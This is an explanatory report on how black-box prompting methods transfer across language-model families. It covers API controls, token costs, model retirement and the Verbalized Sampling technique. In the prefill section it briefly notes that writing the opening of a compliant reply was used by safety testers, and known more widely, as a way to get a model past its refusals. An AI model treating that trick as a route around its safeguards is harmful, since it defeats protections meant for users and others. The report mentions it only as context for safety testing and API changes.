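# Black-box prompting methods for language models: how far they carry over from one model family to another

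## What a black-box prompting method is, and why people use one

A large language model is a program that continues text. When given a question, it produces an answer, and adding a sentence of instructions before the question often changes that answer. A black-box prompting method relies only on changing the text that goes into the model and using the text that comes out. Anyone who can send a message to GPT, Gemini or Claude can therefore use one, even though the companies behind these models do not publish their inner workings.

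A model family is a series of models from one developer with a shared training lineage, such as GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama or Qwen. Researchers usually develop a prompting method on one or two families and then offer it for use on all of them. Whether it works on the other families depends on what the method consists of and what counts as working.

### Prompts, weights and probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are short groups of characters. For example, "encoded" might split into "en", "code" and "d" (Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*). A model's weights are the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that determine the probability of each possible next token. Most of the training uses text from the internet and books. In post-training, which comes afterwards, the developer trains the model further on sample conversations and on ratings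 of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an application's operator places before the user's messages.

Write θ for the weights, x for the question and p for the prompt that surrounds it. The model then draws its answer y from a probability distribution:

y ~ π_θ(y | p, x)

The model samples its output, so the same prompt p and input x can give different answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the user's own examples, which changes its weights θ. A black-box prompting method changes p instead. Such methods are "training-free" in that they don't change the target model's weights, though some still need example data and thousands of queries.

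Dobriban defines black-box access as the ability to see a model's output for any given input, but no part of the process that generated it. If the provider also returns the output's probability, Dobriban calls the access "gray box". Providers differ in how much access they offer.

Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, use this set-up to say what a good prompt is. It is the p that makes the expected loss as small as possible:

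R(p) = E over (x, y*) of [ E over y ~ π_θ(y | p, x) of ℓ(y, y*) ]

Here y* is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for giving y instead. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(p) is the error rate. R(p) depends on the model's weights θ, so there is no mathematical reason for a prompt that minimises one model's error to minimise another's. We can expect it to do so only if the models are alike in the relevant way.

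### What counts as the method

People use the word "method" for three rather different things.

A black-box prompting method can be a fixed piece of wording, such as an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Researchers can test whether it carries over by sending the same words to each model and comparing the scores.

The term can also mean a procedure that writes a different prompt for each model. PromptAgent, an existing search procedure that Davari and colleagues set out to improve, runs the current prompt on a batch of examples, has a language model critique the mistakes, rewrites the prompt and repeats. A user can take this procedure to a new model, but the prompt it produced for the old model may be of little use there. In *EXECTUNE*, Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) go further and train a small "guide" model that writes new instructions for each question, which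 a closed Claude model then carries out. Training changes the guide's weights but not Claude's, and the training examples include only instructions that the particular Claude model had executed successfully.

The third use of the word covers procedures that combine several answers. A user might ask the same arithmetic question ten times and keep the most common result. The prompt can be ordinary, since any gain comes from the repetition. Voting in this way can help one model and hurt another that is equally accurate, depending on how their errors are distributed. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors scatter over many different numbers, the correct number is the most common answer and voting helps. If another model is also right 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong number 50% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy.

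### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

Developers of prompting techniques often describe them as model-agnostic. Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several answers together with their probabilities, is a well-known case. The claim can mean at least three things, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let S_θ(p) be the average score of the model with weights θ under prompt p. Let p₀ be the baseline prompt, the simpler one that serves as the comparison, and p₁ the prompt with the technique added. The gain on that model is

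Δ_θ = S_θ(p₁) − S_θ(p₀)

- **It runs on any model.** A user can apply the technique and measure Δ_θ, whatever the value turns out to be.
- **It helps on any model.** Δ_θ is above zero for every model.
- **It helps by a similar amount on any model.** Δ_θ is above zero and of roughly the same size throughout.

A black-box method needs only text in and text out, so the claim that it runs is true almost by definition. That claim is also the least useful of the three to somebody choosing a technique. The other two are empirical, and the fact that the method does not touch the weights doesn't establish them.

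A method can run on a model without improving its accuracy, as results from Davari and colleagues show. They applied PromptAgent to Penguins, a set of questions about a table of data, on two older OpenAI models. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the search started from a default prompt and raised accuracy from 60.5% to 65.1%. On GPT-4o, it started from a prompt already optimised on GPT-3.5-turbo, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.3%, although the procedure ran without difficulty both times. The starting prompt mattered as well as the model, since the same search from the default prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.9% to 95.2%. These figures are averages over five runs that varied by two to five points, so they illustrate the difference between running and helping better than they measure the size of any effect.

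In the same experiments, a method helped both models but by very different amounts. On Biosses, a test of judging how similar sentences are in meaning, the search from a default prompt added 37.3 points on GPT-3.5-turbo and 6.8 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o had less to gain because it started at 69.9%, compared with 25.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models belong to the same family, where results ought to be most alike.

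### Why people use these methods

People use black-box methods mainly because they work on models that can only be queried. Dobriban observed in 2025 that the most powerful models were closed and that outsiders could only query them. Customers still buy this kind of access to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, so they can't use a technique that needs the weights.

For OpenAI's models, the alternatives to prompting are also shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 7 May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs. The software company Tessl quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". If that is right, prompting can now achieve some of what once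 required training, but the claim is OpenAI's own explanation for withdrawing a product.

Prompting needs no training hardware, though this advantage has shrunk because firms now rent out training as a service. Thinking Machines' Tinker, for instance, lets any customer fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. The customer still has to prepare training data, wait for the run to finish and find somewhere to host the resulting model. A new prompt takes minutes to try, and the user can restore the model's earlier behavior by deleting it.

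Black-box methods help outsiders most. An academic or auditor with an ordinary paid account can test a prompt on a commercial model without asking the developer for special access. A second team can repeat the test by sending the same text, as long as the provider still offers that model.

### What they cost

Extra instructions use tokens, and the user pays for them on every call. OpenAI bills input, cached input and output tokens at separate rates, and other providers do much the same.

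A technique that adds 500 tokens to each prompt adds 500 million input tokens over a million calls. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives a conversion of about four characters per token, which makes 500 tokens roughly a page of text. The table shows the cost of the added tokens at standard rates from Google Cloud, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of early December 2026.

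| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of the extra 500 million | Cost if all of them are cache reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $4,000 | $200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $4,000 | $100 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $1,500 | $75 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $50 | $5 |

The last column reflects caching. When many calls share the same text, the provider can store its processed form and charge a fraction of the normal price for reusing it. The column leaves out the initial storage charge, which at Anthropic is 1.25 times the input price for a cache that lasts five minutes. Text must also reach a minimum length to be cached. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* gives this as 512 tokens for that model, so a 500-token addition would be too short unless it were part of a longer fixed prompt.

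Fine-tuning is a one-off cost. Suppose the user has 5,000 training examples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 15 million training tokens. At the rates in Together AI's *Pricing*, that run costs $15.75 on Qwen3.8 27B, a mid-sized open model, and $225 on the much larger Kimi K2.6. Customers who can still fine-tune GPT-4.1 would pay $375 at OpenAI's rate of $25 per million training tokens. Compared with an uncached prompt on Claude Fable 5.2, where the extra tokens cost 0.4 cents a call, the Kimi run pays for itself after about 56,000 calls. Compared with Claude Haiku 5.5, it takes 4.5 million calls.

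However, tuning costs a good deal more than the training fee. Somebody has to write and check the examples, and the tuned model has to run somewhere. One dedicated H100 chip from Together AI, at $5.49 an hour, comes to about $3,950 over 30 days. That is close to the $4,000 that the extra tokens cost without caching on the most expensive models in the table, although the rental covers the whole of each call and the $4,000 covers only the extra tokens. Google Cloud instead charges by the token for a tuned Gemini model, at the same price as the original in its global region and 1.5 times as much elsewhere. So at a million calls neither option is always cheaper. A short prompt on a cheap model, or one that the provider caches, costs less than almost any training project, while a long uncached prompt on a flagship model may not.

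Extra output can cost more than extra input. If the technique also makes the model write 500 more tokens per answer, the million calls cost $20,000 more on Claude Fable 5.2, where output tokens cost $40 per million. Methods that combine several answers multiply the output cost by the number of answers.

Methods that search for a prompt cost money before the prompt is put to use. In experiments by Davari and colleagues, one search took between about 2,500 and 11,700 calls, depending mostly on the task. At 1,000 input and 500 output tokens per call, 10,000 calls to GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $280. That is modest compared with the running costs above, but the user pays it again each time they move to a new model and repeat the search.

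Lingam and colleagues observe that for models behind such interfaces, the recurring cost of use often exceeds the one-time cost of training. They express the trade-off between reward and cost as J = V − λT, where V is the expected reward on the task, T is the cost of running the model, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to save one unit of cost. A prompt that raises accuracy slightly but doubles the cost can therefore lower J.

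The model may not do what the prompt asks. An instruction makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it seldom reduces the probability of an unwanted answer to zero. Dobriban notes that generative models are not guaranteed by default to be correct, consistent or safe, even when they are set to give the same answer every time.

Lingam and colleagues put a number on this difficulty, which they call executability. For a question s and a set of instructions z, let q(s, z) be the probability that the model carries the instructions out successfully. Averaged over the instructions that the guide tends to write, this gives

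α(s) = E over z of [ q(s, z) ]

Lingam and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model several generations old, solved 70.89% of them unaided. It solved 73.46% with instructions from a small guide that had no special training, and 93.56% once the guide had been trained for executability. They took the small gain from the untrained guide as a sign that Claude could not consistently follow its instructions. But poor instructions would produce the same result, and a guide with only 1.7 billion parameters may well have given some. Part of the 20-point difference between the trained and untrained guides therefore probably reflects better mathematics in the instructions rather than better compliance by Claude.

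## What the interfaces of closed models allow

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's program send requests to a model and receive its replies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell this access, but the controls differ between companies and often between models from the same company. Researchers often write that a technique "needs only API access", but techniques differ in the controls they need. A technique may need only to send and receive text, or it may also need to adjust how the model samples its words, read the probabilities of those words, write the start of the reply, inspect the model's reasoning or train the model further.

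A customer can have one of these kinds of access without others that seem more basic. For example, Claude users could for years write the start of the model's reply but could not see token probabilities.

### Text in and text out

Every commercial model lets users send a prompt and read the reply, though default settings and filters affect what comes back. Most current flagship models are reasoning models, which their developers trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before the answer without being asked. A request that leaves out the reasoning setting runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but with reasoning on Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic warns customers who are switching about this change. Someone who sends such a request to both models is therefore comparing a model that reasons first with one that doesn't, as well as comparing the models themselves.

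Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* also describe safety classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies on Claude Fable 5 and can stop an answer. Customers can have refused requests re-run automatically on another model. A researcher who turns this on and doesn't check which model answered will mix the results of two models.

### Sampling settings

Temperature, written T, changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the model draws one. If token i starts with probability p_i, its new probability is

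P_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 raises the first to 0.94, and 2 lowers it to 0.67. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. The top-p setting removes unlikely tokens. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.5. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

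Researchers set the temperature to zero to make results easier to repeat, and raise it to get more varied answers. If they can't control this setting, they can't compare a prompt meant to increase variety against a range of temperatures.

Anthropic has withdrawn all three settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes them. Customers on earlier API versions get the same error if they set a non-default value on Claude 4.7 or a later model. Anthropic recommends prompting instead.

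henry-fung's proposed code change for a third-party tool, *feat(openai/azure): enable temperature when reasoning_effort=none*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept temperature and top-p only with reasoning switched off. LiteLLM, a company whose software passes requests to many providers, describes the same restriction on GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI does not let customers switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the two rules together leave no way to set a temperature on Astra. Customers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

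Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still accept requests that include the settings, but the settings have no effect, according to a blog post by Schmalbach, a software developer. EvoLink, a reseller of model access, quotes Google's warning that "future model generations" will return an error. On that wording, Gemini 4 should reject the settings, since it is a later generation.

A silently ignored setting is worse for research than an error. Anthropic's own interface rejects sampling settings on Claude 4.7, but OpenRouter, another company that passes requests on, ignores them. A researcher using OpenRouter could therefore report results "at temperature zero" that the model produced at its default temperature.

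### Token probabilities

Some techniques use the probability of each token as well as the token itself. For instance, a program that sorts customer complaints can compare the probabilities of "urgent" and "routine" instead of relying on whichever word the model sampled.

Dobriban works through a more elaborate case, in which a system withholds its riskiest answers while keeping the share it withholds below a chosen limit α. Each answer y to a question x gets a risk score, for example

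ℓ(x, y) = −log π_θ(y | x)

which is high when the model gave its own answer a low probability. The user runs the model on n sample questions, sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, that is the 90th. If future questions resemble the samples, a new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold 10% of the time. This limits how often the system withholds an answer, and doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are right.

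A score based on token probabilities can't be computed when a closed model's interface doesn't return them. The user can replace it with one that needs only text, such as how much repeated answers to the same question differ, but must pay for the extra answers. Any threshold set on the probability-based score is also specific to one model, because another model would assign different probabilities to the same answers.

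Google Cloud documents a setting that returns the log probabilities of the chosen tokens, but the available settings vary by model. OpenAI also restricts token probabilities when reasoning is on, and henry-fung's code removes them from those requests. Claude's interface did not return token probabilities in 2025, and Anthropic's release notes from February to early September 2026 list no such feature.

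### Prefill

Prefill is text that the user writes as the start of the model's own reply. The model then continues from where it stops. If a is the prefilled text, the rest of the reply is a draw from

y ~ π_θ(y | p, x, a)

Prefill gives firmer control than an instruction. Asking for an answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read, makes an opening brace likely. Prefilling the brace guarantees it, although the model can still make a mistake later in the answer.

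In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended writing the start of Claude's reply to skip introductory remarks, enforce formats such as JSON and keep Claude in character during role-play. Researchers also prefilled "The answer is (" to make a model go straight to the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Safety testers wrote the first words of a compliant reply to a harmful request to see whether the model would continue it. Anthropic called prefill a "unique ability" of Claude users. By that account, a method that depended on it was already tied to one family of closed models.

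Even then, Anthropic did not support prefill when Claude was reasoning before its answer. Anthropic removed it entirely in Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, reject a request that ends with a partial reply. The error message includes the sentence "The conversation must end with a user message."

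Prefill fits badly with reasoning because the answer would begin before the reasoning. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 5.5 does not accept prefill even when customers turn its reasoning off. Prefill was also a known way to get around refusals, which may be another reason for disallowing it.

On Anthropic's platform, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still accept prefill, and Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. It suggests using system prompts and structured outputs instead. Structured outputs, which hold the reply to a format the customer specifies, work well for JSON but don't let a tester start the model's reply with an arbitrary sentence. Some customers had instead fixed the format by forcing the model to call a tool, meaning a function in the customer's own software, but Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also reject forced tool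 calls.

Software can also use prefill by accident. In a forum post titled *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 crashed with the prefill error after several turns. The user suspected that the tool had left one of Claude's messages at the end of the conversation.

### Visible reasoning

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer is to change one step and let the model continue. This requires access to the full text of the reasoning and the ability to edit it.

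Customers cannot read or alter the raw reasoning of recent Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that these two models never return it. The customer receives an empty field by default, or a summary on request. If the customer edits the reasoning block in the latest reply and sends it back, the interface rejects the request. Fable 5 also has a refusal category, "reasoning_extraction", for requests that Anthropic blocks under its rules against reverse engineering or duplicating model outputs.

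OpenAI also offers summaries of its models' reasoning, and Google began offering them for Gemini in 2025. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* shows developers how to return the full reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss models, but states that OpenAI will not offer this for its hosted models "for the time being".

Customers can still measure how much Claude reasons. Since 27 May 2026 Anthropic has reported the number of reasoning tokens with each reply, and it bills for them even when the text is hidden. A researcher can therefore tell whether a prompt makes Claude reason for longer, but not what the extra reasoning contains.

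Customers also can't always turn off the reasoning for comparison. Anthropic lists it as always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. This matters for techniques such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, because researchers used to measure their effect against a model that answered directly.

### Fine-tuning, weights and activations

A customer needs fine-tuning to train the effect of a long prompt into a model and then drop the prompt. Google still sells tuning for some Gemini models, while OpenAI is withdrawing its service. In July 2026 OpenAI also barred existing customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI shuts down their base models. Anthropic's release notes for February to early September 2026 list no fine-tuning service.

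None of the three companies gives ordinary customers access to its flagship models' weights or activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a text). Methods that change a model's behavior by adding to its activations therefore work only on open-weight models such as gpt-oss, and auditors of closed models lack the additional evidence that activations can provide.

### Model names and what they point to

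A model ID in a request can name one fixed version, or it can be an alias that the provider redirects. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that Claude aliases moved to the newest version, typically within a week of its release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that since Claude 4.6, an ID such as claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to the same weights, even though it has no date and so looks like an alias. OpenAI still uses both kinds of name. The alias gpt-5.6 leads to GPT-5.6 Sol, while gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 names one version of GPT-4.1.

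A model's behavior can change even when its weights don't. Anthropic says it sometimes changes the software around a model, including the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and that this can produce "minor differences in observable behavior" under the same model ID. A customer who sees only text can't easily tell such a change from ordinary random variation. One precaution is to send the same set of test questions at regular intervals, repeating each question several times per round, and compare the distributions of answers.

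*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of such change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first draft had tested only primes, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. The behavior had still changed, which could break a program that relied on the old answers. Because the study compared two dated versions, it shows what happens when an alias moves from one version to another, but it doesn't measure how much a model with fixed weights drifts.

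### Retirement and replication

Pinning a version works only while the provider keeps it running. The table gives dates from OpenAI and Anthropic for some models widely used in research. The last column counts months from the date in the model's ID, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Date in ID | End of API access | Suggested replacement | Lifetime in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 Nov 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | GPT-6 Luna | 26 |
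| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | GPT-6 Luna | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 Oct 2024 | 19 Feb 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 |

Many published prompting results come from GPT-4.1. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left the API unchanged at the time (OpenAI, 2026). On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice of the API shutdown, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models.

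After a model is shut down, outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on it. They can send the same prompts to its replacement, but that tests whether the result carries over to another model. If the gain disappears, they can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or the new model responds differently. Outsiders can already no longer repeat the experiments by Lingam and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku on Anthropic's own platform. The same will be true of the experiments by Davari and colleagues on GPT-4o from January.

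Access can also end for some researchers before others. TechDevNotes, which tracks changes to Google's documentation, recorded in September 2026 that Google had limited Gemini 2.5 to certain users without deprecating it.

Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" as one downside of retiring them. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make those models public again at some point. Until then, researchers can apply for continued access through its External Researcher Access Program. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Both routes require the company's agreement, which an independent team checking a published result may not get. Researchers who publish every prompt, setting and raw reply at least let others recheck the scoring. If they also test an open-weight model, anyone who keeps a copy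 of it can repeat that part of the experiment.

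## Verbalized Sampling: asking for several answers with their probabilities

Many requests have more than one good answer, yet a language model often gives the same few again and again. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value in a distribution. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave the same pun about a flat tyre all five times it was asked for a joke about cars. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4, asked 500 times to name a US state, answered California about 95% of the time. Newer models have the same problem. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

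Verbalized Sampling is a prompt meant to restore variety in a model's answers by asking for several at once, each with its probability. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as training-free and model-agnostic. It runs on any model that can write a list, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps all of them, and by a similar amount. The measured benefit also depends on the baseline prompt.

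### The prompt

Zhang and colleagues offer a ready-made system prompt that asks for five possible responses to each query. It tells the model to put each response in its own tag, with a text and a numeric probability, and to sample at random from the full distribution. An alternative ending asks only for unusual responses, each with a probability below 0.10. In their creative-writing experiments, they used a similar request in JSON form and defined the number as the response's estimated probability relative to the full distribution.

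In one example, the model returned five coffee jokes with probabilities of 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to 0.47, which leaves 0.53 for jokes the model did not list. An application can show all five, pick one at random with equal chances, or rescale the stated probabilities to add up to 1 and use them to pick one. With rescaling, the joke at 0.15 would have a 0.15/0.47, or 32%, chance of selection. The model has to generate all five jokes even if the user needs only one.

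Verbalized Sampling has two variants. VS-CoT asks the model to reason before it writes the list, and VS-Multi asks for further batches in later turns of the same conversation.

### Why post-training might narrow the answers

Part of post-training teaches a model to write answers that people would rate highly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the raters favor familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge easily read statements to be truer. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias and write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

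r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and π_ref is its probability under the base model, the model before post-training. The base model gives typical text a high probability, so log π_ref is a proxy for typicality, and α is the weight raters put on typicality. The noise term ε is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

A common form of preference training looks for the model π that maximises

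E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when they are identical. A larger β therefore keeps the trained model closer to the base model. This problem has a known solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into an extra power of π_ref, while ε cancels:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

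If α is above zero, γ is above one, and raising probabilities to a power above one makes likely answers even more likely relative to unlikely ones. When answers are equally useful, the r_true factor cancels out and only this sharpening remains. Suppose a base model knows four equally funny jokes and α is twice β, so γ = 3.

| Joke | Base probability | Cubed | After dividing by the sum, 0.100 |
|---|---|---|---|
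| A | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 30% to 49%, and joke D almost disappears, even though nobody thought it was worse than the others.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of model answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both ±0.07. In four other preference collections, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these collections, so the bias isn't limited to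 human raters.

These estimates are good evidence that α is positive, but they don't give the size of γ. The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β = 0.1, putting α = 0.57 into the formula gives γ = 6.7. If the bias applies to the per-token average, its effect on a 20-token joke is 20 times smaller, and γ is about 1.29. Outsiders also don't know the β that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic used, or whether their training follows this objective.

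### Why a request for a distribution might help

Sharpening with γ = 3 has the same form as sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third, but raising the temperature does not reverse it well because temperature acts on one token at a time. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and found that likely tokens are followed by a long tail that mixes sensible and senseless continuations. A higher temperature moves much of the probability into that tail, so the text stops making sense before it becomes varied enough.

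They also prove a limit for an idealised case in which all the valid tokens rank at the top and probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If nearly all outputs must be valid, the model effectively uses at most about 2^(−m) of the valid outputs, where m is the number of positions with more than one valid choice. With ten such positions, that is about 0.1%. Providers of many current closed models no longer let users set the temperature, so users cannot raise it to get more varied outputs.

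Zhang and colleagues change the request instead. Their argument assumes the worst case, in which the trained model gives exactly one reply to any given prompt:

- A request for one joke always returns the same joke, namely the base model's most likely one.
- A request for a list always returns the same list. Picking from it at random gives each joke an equal chance, so four jokes get 0.25 each.
- A request for jokes with probabilities also returns one fixed reply, but that reply can contain the numbers 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Picking by those numbers recovers the base model's distribution.

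The proof for the last case shows that such a reply could exist. It assumes that the list contains every possible answer and that the model states each probability correctly. If every stated probability is within ε of the true one, the recovered distribution is also within ε of the true distribution. The proof doesn't show that the model will state accurate probabilities, and a list of five can't cover all possible jokes.

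The argument also gives no reason to expect stated probabilities to add variety. In the worked example, two random picks from the plain list match 25% of the time, compared with 30% when the picks follow the base model's probabilities. Using the probabilities therefore makes the picks more faithful to the base model but less varied. If Verbalized Sampling produces more varied jokes than a plain list, it is probably because the request leads the model to write different jokes.

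Any list helps for a simpler reason. As *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) points out, a model answering the same question ten times generates each answer independently, so nothing discourages the answers from resembling one another. Within a single list, the model can see its earlier answers and avoid them. The sampler proposed in that paper instead draws a large pool of answers, weights them by the model's own probabilities, and selects a subset whose members are both likely and different from one another. Claude's users can't run it as described, because the interface doesn't return those probabilities.

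### Are the stated probabilities the model's real ones?

Zhang and colleagues checked the models' stated probabilities on one question, "Name a US state". They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 for all possible answers with probabilities, averaged them over ten trials, and compared them with how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for equal probabilities across all 50 states, which is what a plain list gives.

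The stated numbers therefore resemble the frequencies of state names on the web. They differ from how often Claude gives each answer when asked directly, since it said California 95% of the time, while New York is the most frequent name in the web data. A model could produce such numbers from general knowledge of which states people write about most, without access to its own base distribution. RedPajama is also a stand-in for the training data of Claude and GPT-4.1, which is undisclosed. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept on a simple task, and it doesn't show that a model can assign a meaningful probability to a poem.

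Other results suggest that it matters little how the number is defined. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity (a measure that is lower for more likely text). All seven increased variety on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none was clearly best. Lowering the probability limit, for instance from 0.1 to 0.01, generally made the answers more varied. A low number may work as an instruction to be unusual. The number is therefore useful for controlling variety even if it isn't an accurate probability, although low limits also reduced the share of correct answers on factual questions.

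### Results on ten models

The main experiments covered ten models from six developers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1. The models continued poems, wrote stories and wrote jokes, with 100 prompts for each task. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses to each prompt. Direct prompting needed 30 calls, while the plain list and Verbalized Sampling each needed six, with five responses per call.

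To score variety, they converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity s between every pair. The diversity score is 100 × (1 − average s), so 30 identical jokes score 0. The score takes no account of the stated probabilities. These are the averages across models:

| Task | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
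| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling roughly doubles the score of direct prompting on poems and jokes, but much of the improvement comes from asking for a list of answers, even without probabilities. On jokes, the list alone adds 28.8 points and asking for probabilities adds another 3.7, so the list accounts for 89% of the gain. (The appendix scores for individual models give a list average of 57.5, which would lower that share to 85%.) The list accounts for 66% of the gain on poems and 59% on stories. Comparing Verbalized Sampling only with direct prompting therefore overstates how much asking for probabilities helps.

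The appendix gives the scores for each model. Its tables for poems and stories cover nine models, without Qwen.

| Model | Poems: direct | Poems: list | Poems: VS | Jokes: direct | Jokes: list | Jokes: VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.4 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 27.0 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| o3 | 13.2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 49.2 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.0 | 13.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 58.6 | 62.6 |
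| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 59.0 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 53.8 | 63.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.2 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 51.2 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 19.8 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | – | – | – | 28.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 28.0 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.0 |

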